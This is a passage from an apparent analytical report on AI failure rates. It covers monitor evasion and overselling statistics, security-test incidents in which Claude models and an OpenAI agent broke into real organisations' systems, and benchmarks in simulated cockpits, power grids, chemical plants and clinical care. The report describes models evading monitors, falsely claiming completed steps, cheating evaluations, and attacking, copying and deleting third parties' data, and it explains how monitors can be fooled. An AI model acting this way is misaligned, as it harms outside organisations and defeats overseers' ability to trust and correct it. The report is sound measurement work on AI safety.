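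If p is Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% and n is 59, about 0.6% of sessions would contain an offending completion. Conversely, if each of Transluce's severe evasion sessions (1.9% of the total) contained one offending completion, about 0.03% of completions would be offending. The two rates therefore differ about threefold when both are measured per session or per completion, compared with 190-fold when 1.9% of sessions is set against 0.01% of completions.

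The remaining gap does not come from a fair comparison either, because misbehaviour is unlikely to be independent from one step to the next. If an agent that evades one check usually does so ten times in the same session, evasion in 0.01% of completions would mean evasion in about 0.06% of sessions. The two figures also cover different behaviours, users and tasks, and many completions involve no permission check that an agent could work around.

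| Measured by | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of sessions |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate reports that drew an objection | About 18 per 100 sessions |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 misrepresenting completed work | 0.26% of chat replies |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

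A monitor's misses lower the measured rates per completion and per session, but not always equally. If a monitor catches half of all offending completions, the measured rate per completion will be half the true rate. A session with one offending completion will go undetected half the time, but a session with four will go undetected only one time in sixteen if the misses are independent. The measured rate per session will therefore be more accurate than the rate per completion when offending sessions tend to contain several such completions.

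Monitors' misses may well not be independent of one another. Anthropic reviewed security incidents involving its models and tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught them. The monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic found most worrying, because Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that accepts a false premise at one step will probably accept it at the next, so both rates leave out the whole session.

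Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term deception, but it may have missed some. Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

False alarms raise the measured rate, and they add up over a session. A monitor that wrongly flags one completion in 1,000 would flag nearly 6% of honest sessions with 59 completions, three times the rate of severe evasion Transluce found.

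### Attacks on outside systems during evaluations

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in security tests. Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were attempting exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

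Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems and got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

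An internal OpenAI agent broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This incident was separate from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5.

An incident proves that a failure is possible under the conditions in which it happened. That can be enough to defeat a safety claim, as it is under the FAA's guidance. But calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions on which the failure could have happened.

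Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. But the search was deliberately broad and included training runs and evaluations unrelated to security, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. In the UK institute's test, which did give the model that opportunity, about one run in five affected real people or organisations. Neither figure is the rate for everyday use.

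The count of failures is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the group that contained the fourth incident. In the later search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first-stage scan had selected, so it would not have reviewed an attack that the scan overlooked. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same exercise against the same target, and one outside company had built all the evaluations, so the seven failures are not independent.

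Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and additional safeguards are active. That is plausible, but it depends on the triggering conditions being rare, because the failure can be common when they occur. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

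## Failure rates in simulated cockpits, power grids and plants

Records of everyday language model use mostly cover coding and chat, where failures seldom injure anyone. For aircraft, power grids and industrial plants, the closest evidence comes from simulators, in which a model operates the controls and a program calculates how the equipment responds. Models often fail these tests. Most failures look like unintentional mistakes, such as skipped steps and misread warnings, but the researchers rarely checked for cheating.

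### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. Its 73 tasks are based on the manufacturers' handbooks and cover 12 kinds of emergency, such as an engine that stops in flight, an electrical fire, and landing gear that fails to extend. The model plays the pilot monitoring, who handles the aircraft's systems while the captain flies. The captain gives one opening instruction and then takes no further part.

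The cockpit is a program that tracks every switch and instrument. The model has 12 tools for reading instruments, setting switches, looking up weather or regulations, and ending the episode. It cannot set the most important values directly. To restart the Cessna's engine, for example, it has to put the fuel and ignition controls in the right positions before the program will change the hidden value that records whether the engine is running. The program also carries out unsafe commands and does not warn the model that it has broken a rule.

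Each task has a list of goals for the final state of the cockpit, some of them critical, and a list of safety constraints that apply from the first action to the last. The 73 tasks have 259 constraints in total. Some forbid a setting outright, some forbid one only in certain conditions, and some require an action at the start. In the engine restart task, the model must first establish the best gliding speed and must not switch off the main electrical power until a landing is assured. An episode counts as a success only if the model achieves every goal and never breaks a constraint, and a violation still counts if the model later corrects the switch.

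Every model attempted every task three times, which makes 219 episodes per model. These are the results for six of the 12:

| Model | Successful episodes | Episodes without a violation | Tasks with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
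| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, but its 97.3% score does not measure how often the aircraft ended up safe, because a model that fails to put out a fire has missed a goal, which is not in itself a violation.

According to the published shares, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 60 of its 219 episodes. In 54 of those it achieved all the critical goals but missed others, so it missed a critical goal in at most six. It broke a constraint in six episodes. Depending on the overlap, it therefore had 6 to 12 serious failures, in which it broke a constraint or missed a critical goal. That is a rate of 2.7% to 5.5% per emergency, rather than per flight hour.

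### An electrical fire, step by step

In one version of the Cessna's electrical fire, the model has to switch off the standby battery, the main battery and the alternator. It must then close the cabin vents, turn off the heating and air, discharge the extinguisher, and switch off the avionics and eight other electrical loads. Once the model has done all this, the program puts out the fire and clears the warning. The model should check that the warning has gone before opening the vents to clear the smoke and restoring power.

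In one episode, DeepSeek-V4 Pro did almost everything right but left the standby battery armed, reasoning that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", and the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five times, and each time it showed an electrical fire. The model reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset, so it opened the vents and turned the power back on. Five of its commands broke safety constraints, and it ended the episode with the warning still lit.

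Only three of the 12 models ever handled an electrical fire successfully, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 47% of attempts. But eight models successfully handled an alternator failure in the Piper at least 80% of the time. The overall success rates therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. When Yuan and colleagues gave each of the 12 kinds of emergency equal weight, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 65.6%. Neither weighting matches the mix of emergencies pilots face, so neither gives a failure rate for real flying.

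### Steps that models knew but left out

Across all 12 models, 1,604 episodes failed. In two thirds of them (1,068), the model achieved the critical goals but left other steps undone. In 516 it missed a critical goal, and in the remaining 20 it achieved every goal but broke a constraint.

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed episodes from four of the models and labelled 54.4% of them as inconsistent execution. This mostly meant that a model skipped a step, without giving a reason, that it had performed in another run of the same kind of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the four, shows the same pattern. In 88% of the cases where it omitted a step, it had performed that step in another attempt at the same task. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of its omissions. These omissions are closer to random failures than reward hacking is, because a new attempt will often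 succeed.

In 39.1% of the episodes, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook, and some reasons recurred across models. When an engine caught fire in the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The handbook procedure is to open it. In other cases, models left equipment off after a fire was out because that seemed safer, although the procedure required turning it back on.

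These shared beliefs could lead to common-cause failures. If one model closes the cowl flap and a model from another developer reviews the decision, the reviewer may well approve it for the same reason. Greater general ability helped less in the four kinds of emergency where such beliefs were common. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of those episodes, compared with 80% on a set of tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models.

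Few of the failures look like cheating. Some models claimed at the end to have completed steps that they had skipped, but these false claims did not raise the score, which depends on the state of the cockpit. The misread fire warnings are harder to classify. Qwen3.7 Max also decided that a live warning was left over from a fire that had gone out. This may have been an honest mistake, but it was convenient because it let the model finish, much as believing that a target was simulated let Claude Mythos 5 continue its attack.

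Yuan and colleagues used the open model Gemma 4 31B to look for scoring loopholes before the test, but they do not report a rate of cheating in the test itself. The models could not see the goals or write to the hidden values, which removes the most obvious opportunities to cheat. A stronger model might still find loopholes that Gemma missed, as happened in Anthropic's computer-use environments. This is a particular concern for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a record of cheating in METR's tests. Any undetected exploit would make the 72.6% too high.

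### Flying without a checklist

The models had no handbook or checklist and were instructed to recall the procedures from their own knowledge of aviation. Pilots have both in the cockpit, and under the Cessna handbook they need to memorise only the most urgent steps, which are printed in bold. No pilots took the test, so the best model's 27.4% failure rate does not show whether it is better or worse than a human copilot.

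A checklist would probably prevent many of the omissions, since they often didn't result from a lack of knowledge, and the handbook's text might correct factual errors such as the one about the cowl flap. It is unclear how far the failure rate would fall, because the coding agents in Transluce's study often broke written rules they had been given.

In other respects the test was easier than a real emergency. The simulated cockpit changes only when the model sets a control, so a fire does not spread while the model thinks. GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 51 tool calls per episode, and a pilot in a burning aircraft might not have time for them all. But a real captain might notice a skipped step and point it out.

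### Drones and air traffic control

*α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) reports much better results for drones. In its tests, 17 models directed drone missions through conversation with a human operator while the quality of the radio network varied. Several models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both completing the mission and following safety rules.

A score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean that 5% of missions failed. The benchmark uses a fixed sample of only 50 episodes, so it could easily miss a rare failure. Scores for coping with a poor network fell by up to 30% to 40% when conditions got worse. None of the six components of the overall score measures cheating.

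Avoiding other aircraft seems to be harder. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes simulations in which a model steered small drones through shared airspace. Without extra training, the model seldom completed a scenario without a near mid-air collision. Training on examples of good decisions reduced the number of near-collisions.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested nine models on a transcript of the radio conversation from a light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's transmissions one at a time and replied as the controller. GPT-5.5 then graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for the use of callsigns but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness.

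A human expert who graded 180 of the replies was more lenient than GPT-5.5, by about a point in most categories, but also rated correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so the two sets of grades are not independent. Those 180 replies were the ones most similar to what the real controllers had said, which favours the models.

An average grade of 2.1 out of 5 is not a failure rate, so it does not establish Ghazanfari and colleagues' claim that the models failed to give the right instruction "roughly as often as not". The models also had no radar picture or live weather data, and nobody could give every correct instruction without them.

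Some errors were clearly the models' own. Under the most restrictive prompt, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the pilot over to the next controller. Models also invented wind and air-pressure readings, and a pilot who set the altimeter to the wrong pressure would read the wrong altitude. These were mistakes and hallucinations, with no sign that the models were trying to raise a score. Ghazanfari and colleagues do not report a check for cheating, although a fixed script offers little to exploit.

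### Restoring power after a fault

When a fault cuts off part of a local power grid, operators isolate the damaged section and reconnect as many customers as they can through other lines. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, simulated 800 such faults and had agents choose which switches to operate. The agents worked from meter readings, customers' calls and fault indicators, which could be missing or wrong. Before a switch connected two lines, a guard program calculated the effect and blocked the connection if it would overload equipment, push the voltage outside its limits or send power into the fault.

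The five models made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per episode, or roughly one for every five or six faults. Across all the experiments, the guard blocked 15,706 actions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed them without the guard and found that 15,142 (96.4%) would have broken a physical limit. More than half of these violations involved an overload.

The count does not separate minor violations from severe ones. A line or transformer counts as overloaded once it carries more than 100.5% of its rated load, so a slight overload counts the same as one that starts a fire. The guard checked each action against the true state of the simulated grid. A guard at a real utility would have to rely on measurements, some of them faulty, and would presumably miss some unsafe actions.

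The agents also had incomplete information, which suggests that many of their unsafe proposals were honest mistakes. An agent that does not know how heavily a line is loaded may reasonably propose using it. The study does not report a check for cheating.

As in the cockpit, average performance hid a few very bad results. Every model matched the best known plan in at least half of its episodes, but in its worst 5% it did little or no better than taking no action. Conventional methods did better than the language models. When reports were unreliable, a standard restoration algorithm lost 5.4% of the achievable benefit, compared with 8.9% for the best language model. All five models were small (at most 24 billion parameters) and from older generations, so current frontier models may do considerably better.

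Two other benchmarks offer ways to check such results. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 kinds of engineering task, recommends inspecting any task that every agent fails, because the task or its scoring may be faulty. All 12 models failed one of the 73 cockpit tasks on all three attempts, so that task is worth inspecting. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, by Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), agents search for equipment failures that would endanger a grid. A hidden program then recalculates the physics rather than relying on the agent's report, which should expose false claims about the results.

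### Faults in a chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that makes acetone. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions, which the agents cannot override. Each of the 20 scenarios has one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. An agent can respond by starting a standby pump or changing production targets.

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. When agents acted with no check on whether their commands were sensible, it stopped in 7 scenarios with each of GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and in 13 with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. The plant stopped 9 times with GPT-5 nano in a different set-up that let the model make a new decision every five minutes. Each combination ran only once, so the difference between 7 and 9 is weak evidence that one set-up works better than the other.

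Most of these stops are safe failures, because a safety function shut the plant down before anything worse happened. Their main cost is money, which the researchers put at $20,000 per stop. The totals also include runs that ended in damage or a numerical error in the simulation.

The number of shutdowns still matters for safety, since each one is a demand on a safety function that has some chance of failing. Agents reduced the number of demands overall, but sometimes they made the situation worse. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drew off more liquid. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. In another, a vent was partly blocked, and the agent's repeated adjustments emptied a drum elsewhere in the plant, which led to a shutdown after the original fault had gone.

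These look like honest errors of judgement, and some of the stops were not the agents' fault. In four scenarios the plant lost cooling, and no single action available to them would have kept it running safely. Vyas and Mercangöz do not report a check for cheating. Their agents had no access to the thresholds that trigger a shutdown, so they could not have taken a shortcut like the one at the invented water plant, though an agent with wider permissions might have.

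The simulation also paused while an agent decided what to do. Unchecked decisions took from 8 seconds to more than 2 minutes on average, depending on the model. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the fault, so without the pause a slow model would have used up a good part of the available time.

### Nuclear operation and question-answering tests

The evidence for nuclear plants is thinner. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one successful trial in which GPT-4o advised the operators of a test rig on starting it up. The model suggested moving the controls in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, and asked for more information when the situation was unclear. One trial is too few to give a useful failure rate. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how well teams of agents in a simulated nuclear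 control room resisted hostile messages. The teams lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of attacked sessions, but this is not a failure rate for ordinary operation.

Other studies test models only by asking them questions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses questions from the US exam for reactor operators. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten models 200 questions about power systems. The models answered 39.35% correctly overall, and 21.75% of those about whether a system stayed within its limits. Results improved significantly when the researchers provided a numerical solver or verified data about the network, so an agent with the right tools could do much better than these models did unaided.

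*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests whether models can extract the details of spoken instructions. Errors were concentrated in details such as the runway and limits on movement, even when the model had correctly identified the type of instruction. The models did far worse when the text came from speech recognition. A wrong runway could cause a collision, but the test doesn't measure whether a pilot or controller would notice the mistake in time.

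*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) reports better results on a simpler task, in which models only had to label situations as dangerous or normal. On 94 synthetic scenarios, the best model scored 0.964 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms.

A model that answers questions about a task correctly may still perform it badly. Yuan and colleagues also gave six of the models they tested 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models answered between 74.4% and 89.2% correctly, but their success rates in the simulated cockpit ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. Qwen3.5-397B scored about the same as DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the questions, yet it succeeded in only 18.7% of its cockpit episodes, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Such an exam also cannot measure most of the cheating described earlier, because it gives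 the model no alarm settings, test files or safety checks to tamper with.

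## Failure rates in clinical work

The evidence from medicine is better than that from simulated cockpits and plants, because doctors have reviewed models' work on real patients and sometimes reviewed clinicians' work in the same way. In most of these studies, about 2% to 25% of a model's answers or notes contained an error that could seriously harm a patient. Clinicians often did no better when researchers measured them too. Most of the figures are for models that developers have since replaced.

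### Advice on written cases

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released in October, has the most recent results. It tests whether a model can tell which patients need more than routine care. The model reads a summary of a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, lists up to five diagnoses, and may flag one of them as dangerous. Twenty models each assessed 900 synthetic patients, of whom 640 had signs of a serious condition and 260 did not. These are the results for six of the models:

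| Model | Serious cases missed | Serious cases flagged for the wrong reason | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 11.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 13.6% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 11.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 25.2% | 6.9% |

The share of serious cases a model misses means little without its share of false alarms. GPT-5.2, an older model, missed about as few serious cases as Claude Opus 5.5 but wrongly flagged many more benign ones.

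Cortico, which makes clinical software, used fixed rules to decide which cases were serious. It checked the rules against the judgement of two AI reviewers, and a check by clinicians is still under way. The AI reviewers agreed with 84.3% of the recorded misses, so some of the others may have been reasonable answers. But the benchmark leaves out patients whose correct classification is unclear, and in an earlier audit models gave unsafe answers about such patients 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the patients Cortico kept. No clinicians took the benchmark, so the models' failure rates on it cannot be compared with theirs.

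*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised mid-2026) uses doctors' judgments to define harm. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. For each case, the researchers listed about 40 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated how appropriate every action was and how much harm could result from doing it or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed it was.

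A language model then compared each answer with the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that, among general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate (8.9%) and Llama 4 Maverick the highest (24.5%). Both models have since been superseded.

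More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed. Wu and colleagues calculated that a doctor who did nothing at all could cause severe harm in 37 of the 100 cases. Every model did better than that, but a severe omission was possible only in those 37 cases. If 80% of GPT-5.5's severe cases involved omissions, it left out something vital in about 7 of the 37, or 19%.

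These rates probably overstate the danger to a patient whose doctor reads the advice critically. The grader was strict and often counted implied actions as omitted. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of harm in real clinics. Omissions are most dangerous when the reader assumes the answer is complete, and a fluent answer gives no sign that anything is missing.

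The same study tested 101 generalist physicians on six cases each. They scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources, but lower than leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either the physicians or the model achieved. This comparison uses an overall score, so it does not establish that the physicians made severe errors more often. The cases also came from questions that another generalist had found hard enough to send to a specialist.

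### What an average score hides

The overall score in NOHARM gives a severe error three times the weight of a moderate one and 24 times the weight of a mild one. Even so, a plan with a severe error can score well. Suppose a case has one vital action, weighted 24, and ten moderately important ones, weighted 8 each. A plan that includes all ten but omits the vital one covers 80 of the 104 points, or 77%.

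Averaging over cases can also hide the most severe failures. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On its nine scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 had a lower average than Llama 4 (1.8 versus 2.2), but it scored the maximum of 4 on one scenario, while Llama 4 never scored above 3.

A model can also answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on another. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by 262 physicians, therefore includes a measure that counts only the worst of a model's several answers to each question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance fell by a third on this measure. The models in that comparison have also been superseded.

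A hypothetical example shows why the two measures differ. Suppose a model's answers normally score 0.9, but one in 50 contains a severe error and scores 0.1. The model's average is 0.884, close to the 0.9 of a model that never makes the error. But in a set of ten answers, the chance of at least one severe error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and the worst answer scores 0.75 on average.

The measure is an imperfect guide to safety. Scores can fall by a third because some answers are less complete than others, even if none are dangerous. The measure also misses any mistake that the model makes every time, because the worst answer is then no worse than the rest. Researchers can find such mistakes only by testing the situations in which they occur, and changing the details of a case can help. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case by adding facts that should not affect the advice, such as an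 irrelevant past illness, and every model did worse on the variants.

### Notes of patients' visits

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records the conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The physicians checked 356 drafts from their own visits and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

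| Type of error | Notes with this error | Notes where it was serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Wrongly included or misattributed information | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Biased content | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Serious errors appeared in 19 notes (5.3%). One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Omissions were more common than inventions, but physicians rated 22% of the inventions as serious, compared with 11% of the omissions, possibly because a false statement can lead directly to a wrong treatment, whereas the doctor may remember what the note left out.

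The pilot took place in the summer of 2024, so newer scribes may do better. The physicians were volunteers, and each judged severity on their own. They did not assess notes doctors wrote without the scribe, so the study cannot show whether 5.3% is better or worse than usual.

The errors were in drafts, and physicians were supposed to correct them. Of 960 notes for which the supplier provided data, 143 (14.9%) went into the record unedited. If physicians left notes with serious errors unedited as often as other notes, about 0.8% of all notes would have had a serious error and no edits. The share could be lower, because a physician has more reason to edit a note with an obvious mistake. But physicians could also edit one sentence and miss an error in another.

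Other studies count errors per sentence or per fact, which makes the rates look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. A 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one invention and an 18% chance of containing at least one significant invention. Both chances would be lower if errors cluster in certain notes.

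Incorrect entries can outnumber omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could see as well as hear was checked against a human's record of simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors across 2,160 facts (2%), of which 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions. Nine of the incorrect entries were wrong dates of birth, but in another the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

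Surveys of users give larger percentages because they count the people who have seen an error rather than the notes that contain one. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who responded had seen a scribe invent something, and a fifth of those said it happened frequently. A doctor who saw this once in 500 notes would count the same toward the 47% as one who saw it every day.

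### Advice during real consultations

The best evidence from live use comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. During the visit, a tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes for possible mistakes, and the officer decides what to do about them. Researchers have studied the tool three times, each time running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

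The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

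After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on treatment failure, but not a small one.

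The tool shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem, and clinical officers must acknowledge it before they continue. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and judged 31 (3.1%) somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 (1.1%) clearly so. But they considered the clinical officers' decisions to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a baby's heart defect "on any other day" and credited the tool with helping her.

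Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But the group that had the tool included only about 4,700 patients, so the tool could seriously harm as many as 1 in 1,600 patients and still have caused no cases in the trial. The researchers estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

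An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when a clinical officer asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers had asked for advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%) and considered the concern major in 37 (2.5%). The model invented or misread something in 50 consultations (3.4%). It once took "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

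The physicians also reviewed the notes the clinical officers had written before asking for advice. They found a safety concern in 547 of these notes (37%), including 137 (9%) where the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. By this measure, the model's advice was unsafe much less often than the clinical officers' first notes. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the model could build on the notes and a clinical officer might have corrected a first draft without help.

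The researchers found that clinical officers followed 58% of the harmful advice at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice, which suggests that human review is a poor filter. Part of the difference may have a less worrying explanation, however. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that in many the model had endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinical officer who left that mistake in place would appear to have followed the model's advice. Reviews of the patients' later records found no harm from any of the 115 cases.

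OpenAI and Penda ran the largest study. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The researchers report how far errors fell and how many visits it took to avoid one error, and these two figures imply the following approximate error rates:

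| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even when clinicians had the tool, about half of visits had a treatment error that raters considered clinically meaningful, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or a missing follow-up plan. Most of these errors cannot have caused prompt and obvious harm, because only about 2% of patients in the randomised trial at the same clinics had a treatment failure within 14 days. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to show that an error rate in medicine is a poor estimate of the rate of harm that matters under ISO 14971. The tool reduced errors but did not clearly make patients healthier. On follow-up calls, 3.8%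 of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Looking for reward hacking

None of these studies measured a rate of reward hacking, though some included checks for it. Wu and colleagues tested whether models earned higher scores on NOHARM by writing long answers that mentioned everything. When they penalised length, the models' ranking hardly changed. They also kept 70% of the cases private and trained two models on the public ones to see what memorisation would look like. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the models in the main study showed this pattern.

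*MedSafe-Dx* has a more obvious loophole, because a model could avoid every miss by flagging everyone. Cortico closed it by scaling the scores so that a program always flagging the same dangerous condition gets zero. GPT-5.2's high false-alarm rate could be a mild form of this strategy or, equally, ordinary caution.

An earlier version of the benchmark had a worse problem. Its labels disagreed with the AI reviewers on 37 of 142 cases, and the strongest models lost most of their points for answers that the reviewers considered safe, such as warning that a tearing chest pain might be a torn aorta. Training a model on that score would have taught it to leave out such warnings. No one has reported this happening, but training had a similar effect on the diagnostic models that learned to add rare diseases to every case.

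The invented statements in medical notes are fluent and false, but they are not necessarily reward hacking. In the published examples, the scribe transcribed speech wrongly, mixed up two people or added something plausible, and nothing suggests that these errors earned it a higher score. Training on people's preferences may have made models more inclined to fill gaps with fluent text, but the studies of notes did not test this and could not have done so without access to the training.

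The Penda studies show a gap between what researchers measured and what they wanted. The physicians who rated visits saw only the written record, so better notes could have raised the ratings even if care stayed the same. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where the tool prompted clinicians to fill in missing details. The trial also found clear improvement in notes but not in patients' outcomes. During OpenAI and Penda's study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes, but some may have learned what to write to keep the alert from appearing. The alarm count at the invented water plant could also fall for either kind of reason.

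The measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the visits and 13% when physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings may have reflected improvements that the physicians missed, or a bias toward notes that another OpenAI model had influenced. If bias was the cause, a developer who trained the tool on GPT-4.1's ratings would have improved the notes' ratings more than the patients' treatment.

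## Turning task scores into failures per hour or per demand

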